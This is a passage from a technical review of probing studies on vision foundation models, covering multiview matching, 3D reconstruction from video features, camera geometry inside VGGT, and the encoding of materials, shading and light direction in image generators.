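In *Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning*, You, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers to give the same physical point similar features in different views. A single training step on one synthetic object brought substantial gains on other objects. If the features had lacked the information needed to match points across views, fixing them should have taken a lot of training on 3D data. One object can't teach a network much about shapes in general, so the training more likely made better use of information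 that the features already contained, for instance by reducing the influence of position in the picture.

FiT3D fits a 3D model to each training scene, stores the network's features in it, renders those features from many viewpoints, and trains the network to reproduce them from single images. A later method, Splat and Distill, replaces this slow fitting with a network that builds the 3D model in one pass.

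*Multi-View Foundation Models* (Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan, 2025) inserts an extra layer after each block of DINOv2 so that patches in one photograph can draw on patches in others. The extra layers have no effect at first, so the modified network starts out equivalent to DINOv2. Training then rewards it for giving matching points similar features and penalises it for moving far from the original features. The table compares the methods on a small version of DINOv2. Matching error is the distance between the predicted and true positions, scaled to the size of the image. The last column gives accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from their nearest neighbours.

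| Model | Error, ScanNet++ rooms | Error, other scenes | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 0.103 | 0.140 | 62.5 |
| Multiview equivariance | 0.098 | 0.123 | 51.7 |
| FiT3D | 0.086 | 0.138 | 48.7 |
| Splat and Distill | 0.088 | 0.127 | 56.3 |
| Multi-view layers, no camera positions | 0.026 | 0.086 | 58.0 |
| Multi-view layers, with camera positions | 0.025 | 0.078 | 58.0 |

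Most of the improvement comes from small adjustments to the network's existing weights rather than from seeing several views at once. Segre and colleagues also trained a version without the extra layers, in which the network still processed each photograph alone. This cut the error in ScanNet++ rooms from 0.103 to 0.035, which is 87% of the full improvement. A slightly adjusted DINOv2 can therefore process each image alone and still compute features that match well across views. The original's features matched less well mainly because its training never compared photographs of one place from two positions.

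Two things limit this conclusion. First, the network was trained on 140,000 views of ScanNet++ rooms and tested on other rooms from the same collection, so it could have learned patterns specific to such rooms. On other kinds of scene, the full method reduced the error by 44%, compared with 76% on ScanNet++. Specialization to the training data may also be why multiview equivariance, which used synthetic objects for training, does so little for rooms. Second, the same recipe reduced CLIP's error from 0.151 to 0.030, close to the result for DINOv2. Because the training nearly eliminated the large initial gap between the two models, it probably taught CLIP something new instead of rearranging information it already had.

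The ImageNet column shows that, alongside these gains, every method made the features worse at recognition. When Segre and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original features, the matching error fell further, to 0.020, but the average cosine similarity to the original features fell from 0.94 to 0.11. Giving all four legs of a chair similar features helps with recognising the chair, but matching requires features that distinguish one leg from another.

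Segre and colleagues also trained a small probe to predict surface normals in a single coordinate system shared by all the views. The root-mean-square error fell from 56 degrees with DINOv2 to 32 with their features. The comparison isn't quite fair, because converting a normal from one camera's coordinates to another's requires the rotation between the cameras. Their full model receives the camera positions and directions as input, while DINOv2 receives only the pictures, so the DINOv2 probe has to infer the rotation. Testing the version of their model without camera positions would show how much of the gain comes from the features themselves.

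### One 3D space from several frames

Matching determines whether two pixels show the same point, but not where that point is in 3D space. Huang and colleagues set the harder task of placing every visible pixel of four video frames in the first frame's coordinate system.

Their probe is a four-block transformer. In each block, patches exchange information first within a frame, then across all four frames. The probe outputs a 3D position for every pixel, a depth map for every frame, and the position and direction of each camera relative to the first. To score the 3D positions, the researchers align the predicted and reference points with the best overall rotation, shift and scaling, then average the remaining distances between them. The camera score is the share of frame pairs whose errors in rotation and direction of travel are both within a threshold, averaged over all thresholds up to 30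 degrees.

CO3Dv2 contains videos that circle a single object, and DL3DV contains large, cluttered scenes. The researchers multiplied the point errors by ten to make them easier to read.

| Model | CO3Dv2 points | CO3Dv2 cameras | DL3DV points | DL3DV depth | DL3DV cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
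| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

WAN2.1-14B, Open-Sora 2.0 and CogVideoX are video generators, and V-JEPA is a self-supervised video encoder. Fast3R, which was trained on 3D data, leads narrowly on CO3Dv2, one of its training datasets. WAN2.1-14B outperforms Fast3R on every measure on DL3DV, which Fast3R was not trained on.

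DINOv2's row is the most puzzling. Its depth error on DL3DV is lower than V-JEPA's and CogVideoX's, but its point error is by far the highest. Yet in a separate test on CO3Dv2, Huang and colleagues found that DINOv2's features matched points across views more accurately than those of V-JEPA or any of the video generators.

In principle, depth and matching are enough to calculate how the camera moved between two frames. The calculation needs only three matched points that don't lie on one line, with the depth of each point known in both frames. DINOv2's features therefore seem to contain much of the information needed for a shared 3D space, but not the calculation that combines it, and the probe didn't learn that calculation well from several thousand clips.

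A bigger network didn't learn it either. Huang and colleagues trained VGGT from scratch on the same clips, with DINO features that were also fine-tuned, and its point error on DL3DV was 2.751. With frozen features from WAN2.1-14B instead, the error fell to 1.034. The WAN version typically needed less than a tenth of the training data to beat the DINO version trained on all of it. This is good evidence that WAN's features contain much of the combined 3D structure in a form that is easy to extract.

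The results depend partly on the probe. Halving its width raised the point error on DL3DV by 25% for WAN2.1-14B, 19% for DINOv2, 12% for Fast3R and 8% for V-JEPA. The models stayed in the same order, but the best model depended most on the probe's size. DINOv2's camera score of 0.508 on CO3Dv2 also shows that the probe can recover a good deal about camera movement from separate frames when the views overlap enough.

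A more serious problem is that the models don't receive the same input. The probe reads features for four frames, but a video generator such as WAN computes those features from the whole clip, while DINOv2 gets only the four frames. On some DL3DV clips the first frame barely overlaps the others, so no method could link them from those four frames alone, but a video model can track the camera's motion through the frames in between. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extra frames. Giving the probe DINOv2's features for every frame in the clip, or giving WAN only four frames, would separate the effect of the extra frames from any difference in what the models learned.

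The benefit of video training varies. WAN's point error fell by 23% when the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion weights, but the larger model had also trained on additional high-quality video. CogVideoX got 2% worse when it grew from 2 to 5 billion. Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained further on 3D tasks, improved on DL3DV but got slightly worse on CO3Dv2. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because Aether's extra training used mostly large synthetic scenes.

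The models rank quite differently on the matching test than on the probe. Among video generators, those that matched points better also had lower point error, but this relation did not hold across model families. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the random noise they must add before reading a generator's features, which makes the features of the same point less similar between views even when a probe can recover the geometry. They also suspect that some video features encode motion at the current moment, which differs from frame to frame. Stable Diffusion's low scores on the NAVI test may therefore partly reflect how its features were read. However, the noise was very slight and the same at every angle, so something else must explain why its scores fell sharply with rotation.

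### Image-text and video pretraining compared

*Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar probe to compare eight video generators with ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The vision-language models' features were taken from inside the language model, after it had processed the image. This makes them quite different from CLIP's features, which come from an image network alone.

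| Average score | Video generators | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the objects in a clip (average precision, %) | 69.9 | 92.1 |
| Grouping each object's pixels across views (overlap, %) | 13.2 | 22.7 |
| Point error on DL3DV | 0.152 | 0.223 |
| Camera score on DL3DV | 0.527 | 0.330 |

The second row also shows semantic matching without precise geometry. The vision-language models are better at matching the pixels of an object, such as a sofa, across frames, but worse at locating it. Recognising the object apparently helps more with grouping its pixels than information about the room's layout does.

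The averages exaggerate the contrast in geometry. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best vision-language model on this task, has a point error of 0.180, nearly matching CogVideoX-5B's 0.179. WAN2.1-14B has a much lower error of 0.119. Qwen3-VL's developers included explicit spatial and 3D training, which may account for its lead over the other vision-language models, whose errors range from 0.191 for a smaller Qwen3-VL to 0.320. The inputs were again unequal, since the generators received all 76 frames of a clip and the vision-language models received 20. The naming task may favor the vision-language models, since its readout starts from CLIP's text features for each category.

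Changing the number of blocks in the probe from one to six did not change the ranking of four representative models for grouping or 3D positions. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on the probe's size, as with Huang and colleagues' smaller probe, although even the one-block version can compare patches across frames.

Shen and colleagues then joined the features of WAN2.1-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B and trained the same probe on the combination. It scored 92.3% on naming, slightly above Qwen alone, and 0.615 on cameras, level with WAN alone. The two models' features evidently hold different information, and the probe could still use the relevant information when given both. So neither kind of pretraining currently produces everything that a single representation of a scene would need.

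### Judging features by the views they can predict

Predicting how a scene looks from a new position seems a natural test of whether features describe the scene. Feat2GS, a probing method for image models, turns their features into a cloud of small soft blobs called Gaussians, which a computer can render from any angle. It compares the rendered picture with a real photograph, so it needs no 3D labels. However, Huang and colleagues note that Feat2GS fits each scene separately and starts from a reconstruction made by another tool, so the score depends on more than the features.

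*Less Decoder is More Encoder* (Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can predict new views well and still have worse features. Its system, SNAP, has an encoder that combines several views of a scene and a decoder that predicts the view from a new camera position, as DINOv3 features rather than pixels. The researchers trained several versions that differed only in how far the decoder's patches could share information, from no sharing to sharing across the whole 16-by-16 grid.

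With more sharing between the patches being predicted, predictions of new views improved, but the encoder's features got worse at matching points, locating a camera and estimating the movement between cameras. A decoder with access to its whole output can fill gaps by guessing from what usually appears side by side, so training does less to make the encoder record exactly where everything is. When the decoder has to predict each patch alone, the encoder must supply that information.

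The final version of SNAP allows no sharing. A trained readout of its features placed 36.3% of matches within 10 pixels on RealEstate10K, a collection of house-tour videos, compared with 32.8% for VGGT and 14.8% for LVSM, a view-synthesis model with a powerful decoder. VGGT trained on measured 3D structure, while SNAP needed only videos with known camera positions. VGGT was clearly better at estimating camera movement, scoring 0.68 against SNAP's 0.57 on DL3DV. SNAP had trained on other videos from both collections, which probably helped. On Hypersim, a set of computer-generated rooms that SNAP had not trained on, the two were about equal at matching.

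This result makes every generator in this section harder to interpret. A video generator could produce convincing new views because its middle layers encode the layout of the scene, or because its later layers are good at making plausible pictures. The success of a small probe on WAN supports the first explanation for that model, but realistic video alone would not.

### The relation between two cameras

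In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked for a specific geometric quantity inside DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. All three models learned from 3D data to reconstruct scenes from several images, so studying them shows how a network with a shared 3D space works internally.

The point that a pixel shows could be anywhere along its line of sight, which a second camera sees as a line across its own picture. The matching pixel must therefore lie somewhere on this line. The fundamental matrix F, a table of nine numbers, gives the line for every pixel:

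x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions of matching pixels, each written as (x, y, 1). In the simplest case, a camera moves straight sideways without turning. A point then shifts horizontally by an amount that depends on its depth and stays at the same height, so the equation reduces to y₁ = y₂. The matrix for this case is

F = [0 0 0; 0 0 −1; 0 1 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. F contains no depths and describes no objects. It depends only on the two cameras and how they are placed relative to each other.

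VGGT and Depth Anything 3 keep an extra list of numbers for each image that collects information about its camera. Bratulić and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict the fundamental matrix F from this list at every layer. DUSt3R has no such list, so they used the average of its patch features instead. They scored the predictions by how many pixels true matches lay from the predicted lines.

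In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe's error in predicting the fundamental matrix F dropped sharply around layers 12 to 14 and then fell slowly. In DUSt3R, it was already low in the first layers that compare the two images. A linear probe showed the same pattern with larger errors. F is expected to be readable near the end of VGGT because the model was trained to predict the cameras' positions and focal lengths, which determine F by a fixed formula. The sharp drop in the middle is more informative. The same probe did much worse a few layers earlier, so the network must compute most of the relationship between the cameras in between.

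The researchers then looked at attention, which lets each patch draw information from other patches. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern. For every patch in one image, they checked whether the patch that received the most attention in the other image was the true match. In VGGT, many heads between layers 10 and 16 were good at finding the match, starting just before F became readable.

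In VGGT's earlier layers, a chair leg often attended to a different leg of the same chair, a confusion similar to Stable Diffusion's. Features from these layers were better at matching parts across different objects, but they became worse at this in later layers as they got better at matching exact points. VGGT was initialized from DINOv2's weights, so it seems to start with a semantic match and then compare the images to find the right instance.

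To test whether the matching heads matter, Bratulić and colleagues disabled some of them and measured how much each model's camera predictions worsened. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one middle layer made the predictions much worse, while disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had almost no effect. Depth Anything 3 showed a similar pattern, but DUSt3R was most sensitive in its early layers, where its matching begins. Under the broadest interventions, 72% of DUSt3R's outputs were not valid cameras, so its measured errors come only from the valid ones.

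Switching off a whole head could also destroy its other functions, so the researchers also blocked attention only between patches that truly matched, first with a surrounding block of five by five patches and then for the exact pair alone. The damage was smaller but followed the same pattern. When they blocked only the exact pair, neighbouring patches still supplied enough information for a partial recovery.

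This is stronger evidence than any probe score in this section, because it shows that the model's own output depends on these heads. As Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the heads matter because they do matching. The comparison heads came from early or late layers, so the middle layers might be fragile no matter which heads are removed. Disabling middle-layer heads that are bad at matching would test this. The damage to the model's camera predictions also doesn't show that the model has a variable for the cameras. Showing that would require an edit that turns one camera by a chosen angle and moves the whole reconstruction accordingly.

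VGGT can also match areas that are covered in one of the images. When Bratulić and colleagues covered several small areas in one of two images, about half of the heads that had matched those areas still did. The predicted cameras barely changed, while two conventional methods, which match distinctive points and then solve for F, did much worse. Bratulić and colleagues describe this as the model hallucinating the missing matches. A simpler possible explanation is that the surrounding patches showed roughly where the covered ones belonged, since the two cameras were only 10 to 25 degrees apart.

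In a final experiment, the researchers arranged identical, symmetrical objects such as bottles in a circle, so that the scene looked the same from several directions. With a light on one side, VGGT could still recover the cameras, though the conventional methods could not. With symmetrical lighting, every method failed, because only the shadows had distinguished one side of the circle from another.

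## Lighting, shadows and materials

In the ring of identical bottles, VGGT could place the cameras only when one-sided lighting made the shadows differ. It could have used those shadows only as landmarks, without working out where the light was. The best-known probe results for lighting and materials leave the same doubt. Zhan and colleagues found that shadows are easy to match using frozen features and materials are harder, but neither task measures where the light comes from or how much of it a surface reflects.

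### Seven questions about pairs of regions

Each question concerns two regions of one photograph, A and B, whose outlines come with the dataset. For support, the answer is "yes" for a sheet of paper and the table under it, and "no" for the paper and a nearby chair. For shadows, it is "yes" for a person and their own shadow, and "no" for the same person and another object's shadow. The material question uses 46 categories, such as wood, glass and fabric. Scores are ROC AUC, so guessing gives 50. VQGAN is an image generator that builds a picture as a sequence of codes.

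| Question | Dataset | OpenCLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane? | ScanNetv2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 81.3 | 96.3 |
| Perpendicular planes? | ScanNetv2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| Same material? | DMS | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 83.6 |
| Does B support A? | NYUv2 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Object and its shadow? | SOBA | 94.9 | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.4 |
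| Parts of one partly hidden object? | Separated COCO | 81.2 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 84.8 |
| Is A farther away? | NYUv2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 99.6 |

DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion score highest on every question. They differ by less than one point on five of the seven questions. The shadow scores come from only 160 test photographs, so the difference between 95.8 and 95.4 means little. Stable Diffusion has a larger lead on perpendicular planes.

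Image-text training apparently didn't help much with the material question, even though captions often name materials ("a wooden table"). OpenCLIP scored the same as the original DINO, a much smaller network trained on ImageNet without captions.

For Stable Diffusion, the best noise level was 20 for materials, 60 for depth, 160 for shadows and 360 for the same-plane question. Noise hides fine detail first, so this order suggests that the material probe relies on fine texture and the plane probe hardly needs it.

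### Nearness, shape and object identity

A shadow usually touches the object that casts it. If two people stand three metres apart at midday, a rule that pairs each person with the nearest shadow gets both right, whatever the direction of the sun. Shape helps too, since a bicycle's shadow looks like a bicycle. In DINO, the best layer for the shadow question was the second of twelve, where a patch's features still consist largely of its own appearance and position. That is consistent with a simple rule based on distance or shape. DINOv2's best layer was the 29th of 40, so the larger network may do something more complex, or its later layers may carry the same information more cleanly.

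Matching a shadow to the nearest person would fail when the sun is low and one person's shadow stretches to another's feet. Solving a test made of such cases would require the direction of the light. Comparing each probe's score with that of a classifier that sees only the positions and outlines of the regions would show how much the features add.

The form of the probe matters here as well. Suppose the classifier scored an object A and a shadow S with a plain weighted sum, s(A, S) = w · (v_A − v_S) + b. For two objects and their shadows,

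s(A₁, S₁) + s(A₂, S₂) = s(A₁, S₂) + s(A₂, S₁)

The two right pairs always have the same total score as the two swapped pairs, so the classifier can't score both right pairs above the threshold and both swapped pairs below it. This may be why Danier and colleagues' linear probe was close to chance on shadows. Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the absolute difference in each feature, which lets the classifier give similar pairs higher scores.

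But taking absolute values could make the material scores too low. A network might store material in the sum of two features, h₁ and h₂, and shape in their difference. Two regions of the same material but different shape might then differ by (1, −1), and two of the same shape but different material by (1, 1). After taking absolute values, both become (1, 1), and the classifier can't separate them. An ordinary linear probe could read the material exactly from h₁ + h₂. Zhan and colleagues do acknowledge that materials may need more than a linear probe. A simple check would be to train a 46-way material classifier directly on the same features.

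Object identity could inflate the material scores. In one of the paper's examples, the "yes" pair is two framed paintings behind glass, and the "no" pair is one of those paintings and a curtain. A probe could get this right by noticing that both regions in the "yes" pair are paintings. Better test pairs would separate material from object identity, for example a wooden chair with a metal chair (same object, different material) or a wooden chair with a wooden floor (different objects, same material).

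Even a perfect score would not measure reflectance, because pale pine and dark walnut are both wood, and fabric can be black or white. *Reflectance Estimation for Proximity Sensing by Vision-Language Models* (2024) comes closer by training models on features from CLIP and other pretrained networks to predict how much infrared light an object reflects. It covers only 40 training objects and 14 new ones, and most methods overestimated the reflectance of transparent objects. It also tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text alone, which is a good control because any accuracy must come from knowledge of what objects are usually made of.

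### Albedo and shading from image generators

Computer vision has an old name, intrinsic images, for maps that give one physical property at each pixel, such as depth, surface normal, albedo or shading. Shading here means the light arriving at the surface, so albedo times shading should give back the picture. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found a remarkably simple way to get such maps from StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers w into a picture G(w). They looked for a single offset d for each property, such that

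G(w + d) = the map of that property for the picture G(w)

The same d works for every picture, and StyleGAN's weights don't change. To find d, an existing estimator was run on about 2,000 generated pictures of bedrooms, and d was adjusted until StyleGAN's output matched the estimator's maps. About 200 pictures were often enough.

StyleGAN's depth maps of these generated bedrooms had an error of 0.102 relative to those of ZoeDepth, a trained depth estimator, while other estimators' maps had errors of 0.124 to 0.139. The comparison favors StyleGAN because ZoeDepth's maps guided the search for the depth offset.

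Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, yet the product of the two resulting maps reproduced the picture more closely than the product of the maps from the estimator that had guided the search. This suggests that StyleGAN has some internal regularity linking albedo and shading. The close match doesn't show that either map is right, because a method that called the whole picture albedo and set the shading to 1 everywhere would reproduce the picture perfectly.

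They also checked that StyleGAN can't produce just any transformation, by searching for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture, and found none. I would have preferred a control in which every pixel stays where it is but the target has no physical meaning, such as a map that paints beds green and lamps purple. This control matters more because they also found offsets that pick out pillows, lamps and windows. An offset can evidently make StyleGAN output a map of many things it represents, physical or not.

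Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the idea to other generators, including Stable Diffusion, by adding a small number of trainable weights. Their method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = W a + W_u W_l a

Here a is the layer's input. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, while two matrices of rank 8 hold 16,000 in total. Across Stable Diffusion, rank 8 adds 0.17% to the number of weights. The altered network takes a photograph as input and outputs a map of normals, depth, albedo or shading through the decoder that normally produces pictures.

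Unlike a probe, LoRA changes the activations in many layers, so later layers compute with altered inputs. Using Stable Diffusion, Du and colleagues compared a probe, LoRA and retraining all the weights. The table gives the average error in surface normals, in degrees, on real photographs with measured geometry.

| Training images | Linear probe | All weights retrained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 34.4 | 27.7 |
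| 1,000 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 20.3 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

LoRA's error is only 1.4 degrees lower than the probe's with 250 images but 8.2 degrees lower with 4,000, because LoRA's error keeps falling while the probe's hardly changes. Du and colleagues infer that information about normals is spread through the network, where a probe of one layer can't collect it. El Banani and colleagues' results partly support this, since a dense probe that read several layers predicted normals well from Stable Diffusion without altering the network. But LoRA would also improve steadily with more labels if its added weights were learning part of the computation.

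As a control, the same added weights were trained on a version of Stable Diffusion with random weights, and it produced no usable surface normals. So the added weights can't produce normals on their own, but the control doesn't show how much they contribute when the network already has good general-purpose features.

The evidence for albedo and shading is weaker than for normals. Du and colleagues evaluated both only by how well they agreed with another algorithm's output on generated images. They also report that better generators give better intrinsic images, but their figures for three face generators don't support this for shading. As image quality improved from VQGAN to StyleGAN-v2 to StyleGAN-XL, the error in normals fell from 20.0 to 15.3 degrees, while the shading error rose slightly, from 0.0106 to 0.0125.

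Measured ground truth would be especially valuable for albedo and shading because a mistake in one tends to cause a mistake in the other. *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching* (2026) found that, in networks trained specifically for the task, supplying a shading estimate improved the albedo estimate only if the shading estimate was good enough, and that supplying surface normals did not help.

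### The bas-relief ambiguity

Shape is tied up with paint and light too. A bas-relief is a shallow carving that looks much deeper than it is. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved that for a matte object seen from far away, a whole family of flattened, stretched and tilted shapes can produce exactly the same image. If the original surface has height f(x, y), the family is

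λ f(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ flattens or stretches the relief, and μ and ν tilt it. The albedo and the light have to change to match.

To see how it works, combine albedo and surface normal into one vector, b = albedo × N, and the light's strength and direction into another, s. Brightness is then b · s. Take the Z axis to point at the viewer. Flattening the surface by λ without tilting it changes the two vectors to

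(b_x, b_y, b_z/λ) and (s_x, s_y, λ s_z)

In the dot product, λ cancels and the brightness stays the same.

A carving with albedo 0.4 everywhere is lit by a lamp of strength 1 placed 45 degrees to one side. The part facing the viewer has a brightness of 0.28, and a part sloping at 45 degrees, directly facing the lamp, has a brightness of 0.40. If the relief is made half as deep, the slope drops to 27 degrees. Both brightnesses stay the same if the lamp moves out to 63 degrees, its strength falls to 0.79, and the albedo changes to 0.80 on the flat part and 0.63 on the sloping part.

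Shadows don't show how far things stick out. Belhumeur and colleagues showed that the match extends to shadows, and to any number of distant lights, provided each light moves in the corresponding way. Small movements of the object or the viewer don't resolve the ambiguity either. An earlier version of the paper, *The Bas Relief Ambiguity*, gives the example of a carved relief in sunlight, whose shading and shadows change all day without revealing how flat it is.

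Assumptions about an object can settle which of several possible shapes produced an image. If a deep carving painted in one shade looks the same as a shallow carving painted in two, an observer who expects uniform paint would choose the deep one. For faces, *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes a method that assumes left-right symmetry, a forehead and chin at about the same depth, and a total depth of about twice the distance between the eyes. Such assumptions can also mislead people, who tend to see the hollow inside of a mask as an ordinary face lit from the opposite direction.

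Estimating accurate normals from a single photograph therefore requires such assumptions, in the network or in the probe. The ambiguity also suggests a way to test whether a network has one consistent interpretation of a scene. If it does, then whenever it underestimates the relief, it should also place the light too far to the side, by the amount that the formula gives. If it instead has separate features that merely correlate with shape and with light, their errors would not be expected to match in this way.

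### Gloss and colour

The clearest probe result for a material property comes from small networks trained for the purpose. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained generative networks on computer-rendered pictures of bumpy surfaces, with no information about the surfaces' material or lighting. The networks still grouped the pictures by reflectance and by lighting. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reuses these data. It describes 9,998 labelled pictures that vary in relief, colour, lighting and shininess, and another 50, ranging from almost matte to almost mirror-like, that 20 people rated for gloss.

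Storrs and colleagues found that a linear readout of shininess from the network predicted people's ratings better than the true shininess did. It also predicted, for individual images, illusions in which the shape or lighting makes a surface look glossier or duller than it is. The readout did better than the true values because it made some of the same mistakes as people. The probe is therefore a good model of how people see gloss, but it recovers only a correlate of reflectance that shifts with shape and light.

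Five years later, several of the same researchers weakened the argument that such human-like errors show a network separating material from light much as the brain does. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026), they collected gloss ratings for thousands of rendered objects. People agreed with one another but departed from the physical values in consistent ways. Networks needed many layers to estimate the true reflectance, but shallow ones could reproduce the human ratings. Even a network with a single filter predicted the human ratings better than the best network trained on the true values, so agreement with people can come from a very simple image measurement.

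Colour is a little easier to separate from light. *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy* (2024) trained a small network with an objective based on images close together in time, then used linear readouts at each layer to identify both an object's own colour and the lighting. The lowest layers were worse than raw pixels for identifying the object's colour, but the trained network as a whole was better. The network was far smaller than a foundation model, and its training was well suited to the task.

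Few published studies have probed the features of large models such as DINO, CLIP and diffusion models for gloss, roughness, transparency or light direction, and Zhan and colleagues' material question is no substitute for such probes.

### Reading the light from a network's layers

A probe of light direction would need careful design, because in a simple enough scene a linear probe on raw pixels would succeed. If a matte sphere always appears in the same place, the normal at each of its pixels is known. Any three lit pixels whose normals don't lie in one plane then give three equations of the form brightness = albedo × (N · L), and solving them for the light takes only weighted sums of the pixel values. To test a network, an experimenter would have to vary the objects, their positions and their albedo, and compare the results with a raw-pixel baseline.

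*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) probes eight frozen networks, including DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and Stable Diffusion, for the direction from which a camera views a scene. Each feature comes from a small square that always lies inside the object's outline, so the probe can't read the background directly. For diffusion models, all views of a scene share the same random noise. Moving a lamp instead of the camera in this set-up, and testing on lamp positions absent from training, would give the missing measurement.

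The closest result is about identifying which of several lighting conditions a scene has. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, used a virtual house in which a camera took ten pictures at each of about 102,000 positions, one under default lighting and nine under different skies. They trained a convolutional network on these pictures with a standard contrastive objective, which gives pictures from nearby viewpoints similar features. Then they attached a linear classifier to each of the network's four blocks to identify the lighting. Accuracy rose over the first three blocks and fell by nearly half in the last one.

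The objective should produce this fall, because a network can match pictures of one place under different skies more easily if it discards the lighting. Many training methods also encourage this by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colour of their images. The result is weak evidence about light direction because the labels only record which sky lit the scene, and the classifier may have recognised each sky by its overall colour and brightness alone.

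Zhu and colleagues' main aim was to keep the lighting information. They split the end of the network into two parts, or heads. The content head learned to match nearby viewpoints as before, and the lighting head learned to match pictures of different places under the same sky. The total training loss was

L = L_content + α L_light

with α = 1 working best. The accuracy of the lighting classifier then fell much less in the last block.

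The network also got slightly better at recognition. With its weights frozen, it classified 21.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 20.2% for standard training. On ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light, it identified the type of lighting 52.8% of the time, against 50.1%, while object recognition barely changed (28.9% against 28.7%). Training one undivided head on both objectives gave 20.6% on ImageNet, so splitting the head seems to help. However, with three runs per method, the difference is only about twice its uncertainty. Replacing the rendered skies with simple changes of brightness and colour made the gain too small to distinguish from chance. These accuracies are low by current standards because the training set was small, and nobody knows whether a model the size of DINOv3 would also benefit.

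Networks can learn light direction when they are trained to. *UniLight* (2025) trains a shared representation of lighting from several kinds of input, with direction as an explicit target. Rotating the surrounding light moved the representation steadily away from where it started, and removing the direction target made the system much worse at finding matching lighting.

### The light implied by an inserted sphere

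Researchers can test an image generator without a probe by examining the pictures it produces. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed with a flash in 24 different positions. Every photograph contains a real grey ball and a chrome ball. The researchers covered both balls with flat grey discs and instructed a generator to replace them with matte grey spheres. They then fitted a computer-rendered sphere to the generated one, adjusting its material and lighting until the two matched, and compared the fitted light direction with the real one.

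Of the 16 generators, FLUX.1 Fill had the lowest median error, 11.4 degrees, followed by Z-Image Turbo with 11.9. Most of the others were below about 20 degrees. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the worst, at 34.8. On the real grey balls, the fitting method's estimates differed from the reference direction by a median of 9.4 degrees, so the best generators may be nearly as accurate as this test can detect.

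Generators' errors were smallest with light from the front (11.5 degrees) or from above (11.9), larger with light from the left or right (22.7 and 20.0), and largest with light from above and behind (41.9). Generators also shifted the light towards the camera. On a typical generator's fitted line, a sphere lit from 30 degrees to one side corresponded to a real light about 54 degrees to that side. Still, they were not simply lighting every sphere from the front, which would have given errors of at least 45 degrees for light from the left or right, as the benchmark defines those directions.

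A generator might produce these results by copying the shading of nearby objects. Giroux and colleagues use the second sphere to argue against this, because a flash inside a room lights different places from different directions. For 12 of the 16 generators, the angle between the lights on the two spheres was typically within 5 degrees of the real angle. They conclude that most models infer the lighting of the whole scene. I find this less convincing than the direction results. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose spheres showed little of the variation, fell short by only 7.3 degrees, so the real variation was probably not much larger than the 5-degree margin. The median error can also be near zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel out. A better test would be whether the generated angle rises and falls with the real one from scene to scene.

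Getting the light's colour right and getting its direction right seem to be partly separate abilities. Hunyuan 2.1 had the second-largest direction error but was one of only two generators whose typical colour error was too small for people to notice easily. A model can do well on colour by matching the surroundings, which editing models are probably trained to do often. The generators also failed to separate the sphere's reflectance from the lighting, since specifying its albedo in the prompt did not significantly change its brightness.

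None of the models released after FLUX.1 Fill (November 2024) beat it, and larger models were no better than smaller ones. The FLUX.2 model with 32 billion weights had an error of 15.8 degrees, and the one with 9 billion had an error of 15.7. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train for pictures that look good to people. In earlier experiments with real objects, people began to notice inconsistent lighting only at errors of about 30 to 40 degrees, and most of the generated spheres were well within that limit.

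## Whether the rest of the model uses what is encoded

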